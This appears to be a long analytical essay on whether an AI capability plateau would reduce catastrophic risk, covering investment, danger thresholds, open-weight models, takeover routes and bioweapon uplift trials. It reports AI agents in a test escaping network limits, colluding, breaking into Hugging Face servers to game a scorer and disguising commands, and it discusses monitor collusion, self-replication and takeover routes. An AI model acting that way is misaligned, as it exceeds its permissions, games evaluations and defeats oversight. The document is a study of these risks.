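Share prices can fall without investment falling. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that five technology companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. That was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft's operations covered its spending. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

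If share prices stay low, a bust could slow AI progress in stages:

1. Lenders and investors demand higher returns, so money for data centres becomes more expensive.
2. Companies order fewer chips and cancel or postpone some buildings.
3. A year or more later, developers have less new compute than they would have had.
4. They run fewer experiments and smaller training runs, and the models that follow are weaker than they would have been.

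The rating agency Moody's takes the first two stages seriously. It warns that higher financing costs could eventually restrain spending, above all at companies with weaker finances, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). But it still estimates that six companies could spend over $1 trillion in 2027. Much of the money is already committed, including about $1 trillion in data-centre leases that have not yet begun. After the elections, Morgan Stanley pushed back to 2029 a fifth of the data-centre capacity it had forecast for 2028 but kept its spending forecast, as The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley retains USD 3.4 trillion AI spending forecast* reports.

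Even after a severe spending cut, developers would have more compute each year, because new chips add to those already running. If the five companies halved their quarterly spending, it would fall to about $115 billion, which is still more than they spent a year earlier, when models were improving quickly. A bust could slow a developer that depends on outside money sooner, since the developer might have to cancel training runs within months. But a bust could cause a lasting stall only if spending stayed low for years and better algorithms didn't make up the difference.

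### Pauses and withheld models

Developers can also choose to stop work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI announced that it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

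Short pauses hardly affect the trend. If time horizons double every four months, a model released two weeks late has a horizon about 8% below the trend for its release date. METR couldn't detect a difference that small, because its margins of error are far wider.

A withheld release can be more misleading, because outsiders see no new model even though one exists. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved the model after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its limits, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in September. Someone who followed only public releases might have thought that technical progress had run out. thezvi notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

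The public frontier is the best AI that outsiders can use, and the internal frontier is the best that any developer has. Suppose a company normally releases models two months after finishing them, then lengthens the delay to eight months. The public would see no progress for six months. If the length of tasks the company's models could complete kept doubling every four months, its internal models would be able to complete tasks 2.8 times as long at the end of those six months as at the start.

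This gap is already visible in mathematics. The European Mathematical Society (2026) complained that the OpenAI model behind the Navier–Stokes result was not generally accessible, and Alpöge used an internal version of Claude for his proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such models matter for the plateau argument because a model could escape or be stolen even if nobody outside the company can use it.

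A sceptic might fairly answer that a model too unruly to release is a kind of technical failure. If every stronger model had the same problem, the AI that people use could stop improving. But L would still include the withheld models, and a plateau would offer little reassurance if developers couldn't control the models they had already built.

### Reading the next headline about a stall

Four questions help to decide whether a report that AI is stalling is evidence for premise 1.

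1. Did somebody measure what AI can do? If the report is about users, profits or share prices, it gives at most indirect evidence.
2. If investment fell, did companies cut their spending on compute, and has enough time passed for this to affect new models?
3. If a model is late or missing, did the developer fail to build it, or did it decide not to release it?
4. If new models scored no better than old ones, was there room left on the test, did the comparison include the best internal models, and did other developers find the same?

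## The capability each route needs, and why it changes

A plateau would fix L, the level at which AI stops, but the thresholds that premise 4 compares with L could still change, because they also depend on defences, access and prices. Suppose a model can talk a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. If its developer runs it on guarded servers and admits only forty vetted laboratories, a terrorist group gains nothing from it. If anyone can download the same model, the group can use its guidance. If every company that sells DNA also checks its orders, that guidance may be of little use.

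A group that fails this year can also try again next year. Testing premise 4 therefore means asking what a particular group could do with AI at level L over however long it keeps trying, given its budget and the defences it faces.

### How developers define dangerous abilities

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six "tripwires", abilities that should oblige a developer to take costly precautions. To qualify, an ability had to threaten enormous damage, such as a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing over $10 billion, even after people had reacted to it. AI that helps with fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their fraud detection after the first losses. "No AI risk is only about AI," he writes. Several of his tripwires specify a user, such as someone with a college education and a moderate budget, and the one for persuasion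 measures its effect per dollar. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that make commitments of this kind.)

The danger levels that developers use follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and another for AI that automates research. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes OpenAI's two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

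| Level | What the model must be able to do | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon | Treated as reached |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Not reached |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all the company's researchers at up to five times their cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Not reached, though critics disagree |
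| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove bottlenecks to large attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably protected targets | Reached |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new attack on such a target from a general goal | Reached |

In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities (*System Card*, 2026). It had reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, "with some uncertainty". OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and later gave the same rating to GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber.

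The disagreement is about automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November models, thezvi agrees that the models fall short of CB-2. But he argues that METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up inside the company is too close to a doubling for Anthropic to rule one out. METR's margin of error includes a doubling, which supports his argument, but the estimate is for a stronger internal model than the ones Anthropic released.

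Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. One of its 2024 levels, which Karnofsky quotes, covered models that significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. In 2025 Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered an early warning for one of its cyber levels but had not reached the level itself.

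A model can cross some of these thresholds without changing. Suppose an AI could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers but cost 20 times as much as they do. It would fail the first test for automated research, which allows at most five times their cost. If the AI's price fell fivefold in a year, the same AI would cost four times as much as the researchers and would pass.

AI companies also revise their capability thresholds. According to Anthropic (2026), the company added a weapons threshold in March 2025 for AI that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The current CB-2 threshold instead concerns a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that, without AI, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide. Anthropic revised the wording again in May 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework in August, according to *OpenAI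 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### What reaching a level means

A danger level is the condition in an if-then rule. Anthropic explains that when a model reaches one, the developer should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The levels don't predict whether a catastrophe will follow or how likely one is.

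Who has access to a model explains much of the gap between what it can do and the harm it causes. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is available to the public, with software that blocks dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer of these requests and is available only to vetted users. Although Terra is rated Critical, OpenAI likewise offers it to ordinary subscribers, with the protections built for Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it judges protections by considering both a model's capabilities and who has access to it.

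Still, the declared levels are awkward for premise 4. If a model is too weak to help make a weapon, its developer can argue that it is safe for that reason. Once the developer treats the model as able to help, it has to argue from safeguards or from the other difficulties an attacker would face. If AI had stopped improving in November 2026, the developer still could not have gone back to arguing that its model was too weak.

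A sceptic can reply that companies set these levels cautiously and that tests are easier than real attacks. Karnofsky makes a similar point about what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests anyone could practically run. A model might pass even those and still be unable to cause a catastrophe. But he thinks that if a model passes, developers should assume the danger may be real, because they would have no better test to rule it out.

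The levels also leave out two of the four routes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six kinds of catastrophic risk. Leading developers typically test for three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. Nobody has an equivalent test for the point at which a ministry depends too much on AI, or at which a rival's AI makes a government fear a first strike.

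Chin also separates harm caused by a model succeeding from harm caused by it failing. An army might connect a mediocre model to its early-warning radar, and the model might mistake a flock of birds for missiles. A better model would be safer there, so the threshold for that harm isn't a minimum level of capability.

### Falling prices

Existing AI abilities become five to ten times cheaper each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT FutureTech, and a rough estimate from Epoch AI. At the lower rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost $2,000 after one year, $400 after two and $80 after three.

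Lower prices let an attacker make more attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independently of the others, and the attacker has $1 million. At $10,000 an attempt, she can afford 100, and her chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. At $80 an attempt, she can afford 12,500, and success is almost certain. To bring her chance back to 9.5%, defenders would have to make each attempt about 125 times less likely to succeed.

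This calculation fits a search for software flaws better than an attempt to grow a virus, where each try takes laboratory work that AI doesn't make cheaper. It also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time, since running a thousand copies is then no better than running one.

Recent releases show how quickly a high level of ability can become cheaper. OpenAI gave Terra its Critical rating about eight weeks after Astra. The company says Terra matches Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token, though it still recommends Astra for the most complex coding. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matches or exceeds its predecessor on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task.

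Whether prices would keep falling like this after a plateau depends on what caused the plateau. The MIT researchers attribute a roughly threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, and the rest of the fall to cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Suppose again that the price of compute would otherwise halve every three years.

| What stops | What still lowers the price | Cost of the $10,000 task after three years |
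|---|---|---|
| Neither chips nor algorithms | Everything | $80 |
| Cheaper chips | Algorithms, at 3 times a year | $370 |
| Better algorithms | Chips, at half the price every three years | $5,000 |
| Both | Competition, until profits disappear | Somewhere below $10,000 |

The last two rows support the sceptic's case, because the conditions most likely to make a stall last would also end most of the fall in price. But a stall could have other causes. If developers ran out of useful data, for example, engineers could still make existing abilities cheaper. Even with no new ideas, developers could keep training small models to imitate large ones until the small ones caught up.

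### Open-weight models and better tools

Anthropic can block dangerous requests to Fable because the model runs on computers Anthropic controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and modify it. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall on its capabilities index. The true gap is probably longer, because benchmarks may overstate how capable open-weight models are and the comparison excludes unreleased models. But after a plateau, the leading models would no longer be improving, so open-weight models could catch up over time.

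Running out of better algorithms would not stop the followers, because they could use the methods the leaders had already found. They could also train their models on the outputs of better ones (distillation). The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's complaint that some groups are trying to do this with its models. A shortage of chips or money could stop the followers, or their governments or owners could decide not to publish the models. Unless one of these happens, anyone with suitable computers can eventually have AI at L with no safeguards after a plateau at that level.

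People also get more out of a finished model by giving it better prompts, a web browser or a program that checks its work. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most improved performance on the relevant tasks by as much as training with over five times more compute would have, and typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Today's models already come with many of these tools, so the remaining gains may be smaller.

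If such gains raise what the best AI systems can do, AI has not, strictly speaking, reached a plateau. But a chart could easily miss them. OpenAI wants to base capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that this measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A regulator who watched only perplexity could announce a plateau while users were still finding techniques that made the same models more capable. Neither expensive chips nor a shortage of training data would stop those users, though they would presumably run out of useful techniques eventually.

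### Time for defenders

Time can help defenders as well as attackers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when a dangerous ability first appears in a few expensive models and when almost anyone can use it. She expects that attempts to prevent this spread entirely will fail, so she wants governments and companies to use the buffer to prepare.

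In a plateau, the buffer of time to prepare for existing abilities would still run out as those abilities became cheap and widespread. But no new dangerous abilities would appear at the frontier, so defenders could concentrate on one known set of threats, which is a large advantage over their position today.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. They divide it into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. To limit the harm from attacks on a power grid, for example, a government could make it harder for criminals to get the AI, the grid operator could fix its own software, and engineers could keep spare transformers ready. Only the first depends on controlling who has the AI, so the other two would still work after an open-weight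 release.

Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and repair flaws in its Firefox browser, and the results offer some evidence that defenders can make progress against attackers. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says each round has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1.

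Both observations make sense if each model can find only some of the flaws. Repeated searches with one model gradually exhaust the flaws it can find, and a better model then finds others. If no better model ever came, a well-run project could repair nearly every flaw that AI at L could find, except those in new code. But while browsers update themselves within days, a water company may run the same unpatched control system for twenty years. Defenders of such systems would benefit from a plateau only if somebody paid for the repairs, and a government that had read that AI was stalling might see less reason to pay.

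Time therefore affects the four routes differently. The entries below are rough judgements about AI that has stopped improving.

| Route | Ability the AI needs | Scale of use needed | Whom time helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Planning, deceiving and hacking well enough to resist shutdown | One system that can copy itself, or many trusted systems acting together | Defenders, if they use it to test and contain the models before giving them more access |
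| Misuse | Expert help with a weapon, or skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Possibly one small group for a pathogen; many attacks at once for a cyber catastrophe | Attackers while access spreads; defenders wherever they finish screening, patching and stockpiling first |
| Conflict | A real military or policing advantage, or merely a rival's belief in one | The armed forces or police of a state | Unclear: fear of a sudden AI breakthrough fades, but states deploy more of what they have |
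| Gradual disempowerment | Work good and cheap enough to replace people | Much of the economy and government | There is no attacker, but dependence grows unless institutions deliberately keep people in charge |

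## Takeover by misaligned AI

Premise 4 seems most plausible for AI takeover. A terrorist needs AI only as a helper, but an AI system trying to take over would have to defeat the people trying to stop it, and then keep defeating them. That seems to require a system much more capable than the AI of late 2026.

### What a takeover requires

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets the bar lower than that. He thinks a dangerous system needs neither superintelligence nor the ability to do everything a person can. It needs three properties:

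1. Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some kind of work that brings real power, such as hacking, scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
2. Agentic planning: it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve an objective, and carries them out.
3. Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or stopped people from turning it off.

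AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, could plan, but it modeled only the Go board. A system with all three properties could work out that power helps with nearly any objective, since it can't finish a task if someone switches it off. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

The best models of late 2026 may already have these properties in one field. Several have OpenAI's Critical rating for cyberattacks, though that doesn't necessarily make them better than the best human hackers. The same models are much weaker at research that requires judgement. So a plateau at this level might not keep AI from meeting Carlsmith's conditions. But he defined them broadly, and says that some systems that meet them might not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

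The sceptic's stronger argument is that a system seeking power might not succeed. It must acquire resources such as computers and money, survive human countermeasures, and gain control that people can never take back. Countermeasures are sometimes easy. For example, a laboratory might notice that a model has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shut it down. They are much harder if the model has copied itself to an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith also points out that a system can outperform every individual human and still lose to human organisations, which have their own technology, including AI that does what they want. After a plateau, the defenders' AI could be as capable as the system trying to take over.

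### Superhuman AI and very many ordinary AIs

The best-known takeover scenario requires AI far more capable than humans, usually developed with the help of AI that speeds up AI research. A plateau near human level would rule out this scenario by definition.

In the other version, millions of roughly human-level AIs are in charge of weapons and much of the economy, and strategic competition between them and people causes the destruction, without any single AI having to win. Cappelen and colleagues raise this scenario as an objection to relying on a technical plateau for safety. They call it "supernumerosity", a term from the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no one person or institution rules it. He thinks the human position would be "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems sought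 power in ways nobody intended and also drove most of the world's scientific and economic growth.

People might put such systems in charge even without trusting them. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and win elections for their users. The chimpanzees work for food and entertainment, and would seize power if that got them more of both. A politician who refused their help would lose to one who accepted it, and more people would die in a country that refused it during a pandemic.

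For supernumerosity, it matters a great deal whether AI plateaus just below human level or just above it. Suppose an arms factory employs 1,000 people. If AI can do 90% of the work, the factory still needs 100 of them; at 99%, it needs ten. Those ten can notice that something is wrong, refuse to go on or switch the machines off. If AI improves slightly more and can do all the work, the factory needs nobody, and a takeover no longer requires any worker's cooperation.

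Passing human level also removes a limit on the number of AI workers. Until then, some work still requires people, and the supply of those people limits how many AI workers the economy can use. After that, the only limits are chips, electricity and raw materials. If the price of running an AI halved every three years after the plateau, a budget that paid for a million copies at first would pay for about a billion after thirty years. The risk of takeover could therefore keep growing for decades after a plateau just above human level.

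A plateau just below that level would offer weaker protection than the factory example suggests. Dictators also depend on soldiers and engineers, and control them with pay and threats. An AI system with money could hire people who didn't know they were working for an AI. A model that matched any office worker might still need robots or people to repair a power station.

### Tests of self-replication

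An AI that could copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running would be much harder to shut down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that models were unlikely to copy themselves this way in real-world conditions.

That caution is understandable, because real replication requires several successes in a row. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would have only about a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of passing all four. It would then have to keep paying for its computers without attracting attention. But models have improved since those tests, and a model that can retry easily doesn't need a high success rate, so the results do not show that a plateau at the 2026 level would prevent self-replication.

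### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of what AI agents do outside a simplified test. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with fewer safeguards than public models have, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that the company never planned to release. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

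OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

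The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flags by cheating, but they had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flags. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

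Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board beforehand joined the attack anyway. At least one declined after reasoning that another agent's activity was malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had disguised commands as different ones.

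METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable" to analyse it. The disguised commands they found were small tests, but they would have been less likely to find better-disguised ones.

### Two readings of the incident

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) as "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. By the time of the incident, hundreds of agents were running long projects together.

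The slow response supports her alarm. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system on 8 July, and agents set up a new message board there the same day. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert finally exposed them on 19 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that its own agents had carried out the attack.

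In Cotra's route from there to takeover, agents first set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They recruit newer and more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gradually gain control of the company as its staff delegate more work. By then, governments and armies may depend on the company's systems. A plateau would end the supply of more capable models, and much of this route looks implausible without them. But the plateau might not prevent the hidden operation. In August, Cotra expected agents to be able to set one up within about six months, so a plateau in early 2027 could come just after they became able to do so. She adds that the July agents were hardly trying to hide from people.

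The attack looks less alarming given that it didn't last. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff detected the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. They removed the attackers' access, replaced the stolen credentials and found no sign of tampering with the models that the public uses. They managed this even though the commercial models they tried first blocked their requests, because safety filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, and they had to switch to an open-weight model. A plateau would give defenders time to fix problems like this.

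The agents also depended on people, because they needed OpenAI's chips and electricity and had no way to replace either. Many of their runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

Barak, who works at OpenAI, gave a reason for calm in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, which he wrote before the attack became public. He describes current models as having "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or pursue it too eagerly but don't secretly pursue some unrelated goal. The agents' interest in the scorer fits this description quite well. But he also infers that developers can use one model to monitor another, because two models with different instructions won't collude. In July, agents with different tasks did collude, and OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning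 about their own task altogether. These agents all stood to gain from fooling the same scorer. A monitor wouldn't, so his inference may still hold for monitors, but it now needs testing.

It is also hard to say what halfway to takeover means. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from a first failure to a catastrophe needs its own evidence. Harm has to spread, and people have to fail to stop it and then fail to recover. In July the harm spread to a second company, but people stopped it. Cotra argues persuasively that the agents' behaviour got worse quickly, but that is little evidence of how difficult the remaining steps are.

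### How low the plateau would have to be

The steps to takeover therefore differ in how much a plateau at the late-2026 level would help. These are rough judgements.

| Step | What existing systems can do | Would the plateau block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meet Carlsmith's three conditions | Probably close, in hacking | No |
| Seek access against instructions | Hundreds of agents did so in July | No |
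| Acquire computers and money, and keep them | Some of the skills, in simplified tests | Uncertain |
| Survive countermeasures | The July agents failed, but hardly tried to hide from people | Probably, if defenders use AI as good as the attacker's |
| Hold control permanently | Far from running power stations, chip factories and armies without people | Yes, unless control survives through people who keep cooperating |

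A plateau would also make warnings like the July attack more useful. Carlsmith doubts that warnings are enough while AI keeps improving, because more capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. Visible incidents could therefore become rarer while the underlying problem remained. A plateau would reduce that worry but not his other doubts. A developer who penalises a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect, and companies under competitive pressure may use a model they know to be unsafe. Even a danger that people understand can go unsolved for decades, as climate change has.

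Carlsmith's own estimate gives a sense of how much the plateau would help. He multiplies the probabilities of six claims, each conditional on the ones before it:

- Building systems that meet his conditions becomes possible and affordable by 2070: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look useful: 40%.
- Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
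- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%, although in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If AI stops at the late-2026 level and that is already enough to meet his conditions, the first probability becomes 100% and the total rises to 7.9%. If the plateau also makes power-seeking ten times less likely to grow into permanent disempowerment, that probability falls from 40% to 4% and the total falls to 0.8%. The tenfold reduction is invented, but the steps in the table suggest that a plateau would lower the risk mainly by making this step less likely.

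The first four claims alone give a 21% chance of over $1 trillion of damage, and this calculation doesn't reduce that figure. Carlsmith had more capable systems in mind, so the figure is probably too high for the AI of 2026. Still, a plateau could make a permanent takeover very unlikely while leaving a considerable risk of a disaster that people eventually bring under control.

For a plateau to make takeover itself very unlikely, AI would have to stop improving before it could do without human workers, and preferably before it could sustain a hidden operation against defenders with equally good AI. The systems of late 2026 seem well short of replacing all human workers, but they may be less than a year of progress away from sustaining such an operation.

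## Biological weapons and general-purpose AI

In 2025 AI developers began to act on the possibility that a model could give a terrorist the expertise to start an epidemic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter biological safeguards in May, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies called this a precaution. Neither had shown that its model could enable a beginner to make a biological weapon, but they could no longer rule it out, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains.

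By June 2026 Anthropic also thought that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts developing a new weapon and materially raise their chance of success. It still concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, Anthropic's danger level for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The judgment rests largely on watching people work with the model. In one exercise, five teams worked on catastrophic scenarios, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. In another, six biologists worked with language-model experts on a beneficial problem, to see whether they could match the world's leading specialists. Reviewers found the model excellent at mastering the literature and combining fields, but weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors.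 Those weaknesses cover much of what a team would need a rare specialist to do. Five teams are too few to measure how much the model helped.

Anthropic considers the risk of a catastrophe from new weapons low for this model, but higher than for any earlier one. It also thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing it, though it doesn't believe states are making this a priority.

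### Tests on paper

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. These questions are a better test than textbook facts because much laboratory work is finding out why something failed. About three dozen leading experts each answered part of the test and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times, while the latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

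But a beginner has to know what to ask. Beginners who took the test with the help of models scored 28%, far below what the latest models score alone. The beginners used older models, which explains part of the gap. The rest is presumably because they left out details that mattered or rejected correct answers.

Non-experts are still much better at planning laboratory work with AI than without it. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for producing a virus as people who had only the internet. If one in ten people would succeed without AI, about one in three would succeed with it.

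### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to practical work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

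Participants worked alone and without instructions on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered people or may have more than doubled their chance of success.

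The comparison is based on nine successes, so it cannot rule out much. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

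Other studies show a similar split. Most of those in the table come from a list in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Study | Participants | Kind of task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Written | No significant benefit |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Non-experts | Written | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan |
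| Eight sets of biology tasks, 2026 | 57 beginners | On a computer | 4.2 times as accurate |
| Anthropic study, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of benefit |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Better results, but too few people to be sure |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 beginners | Laboratory | No significant benefit on the main outcome |

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the large trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

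However, tacit knowledge explains less than it first seemed to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. On one task, 56 people in the AI group had apparently made the right choices on paper, but only 12 succeeded, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a correct approach in their last attempt, and their success rate was 41%, compared with 21% for the original 56.

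The models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger benefit. The 41% could be too high, though, because people who made the right choices on paper may also have been better at laboratory work.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, yet more than half of the beginners without AI learned to do it, which supports this view. But hardly anyone in either group completed all three central tasks.

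The trial was also easier than a real attack because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. An attacker would also have to produce and release the pathogen. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone.

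However, AI may help beginners least. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on chemistry, it also noticed that the model gave more help to people who knew more. A disaffected biology graduate is therefore a more worrying user than most of the people in the trial.

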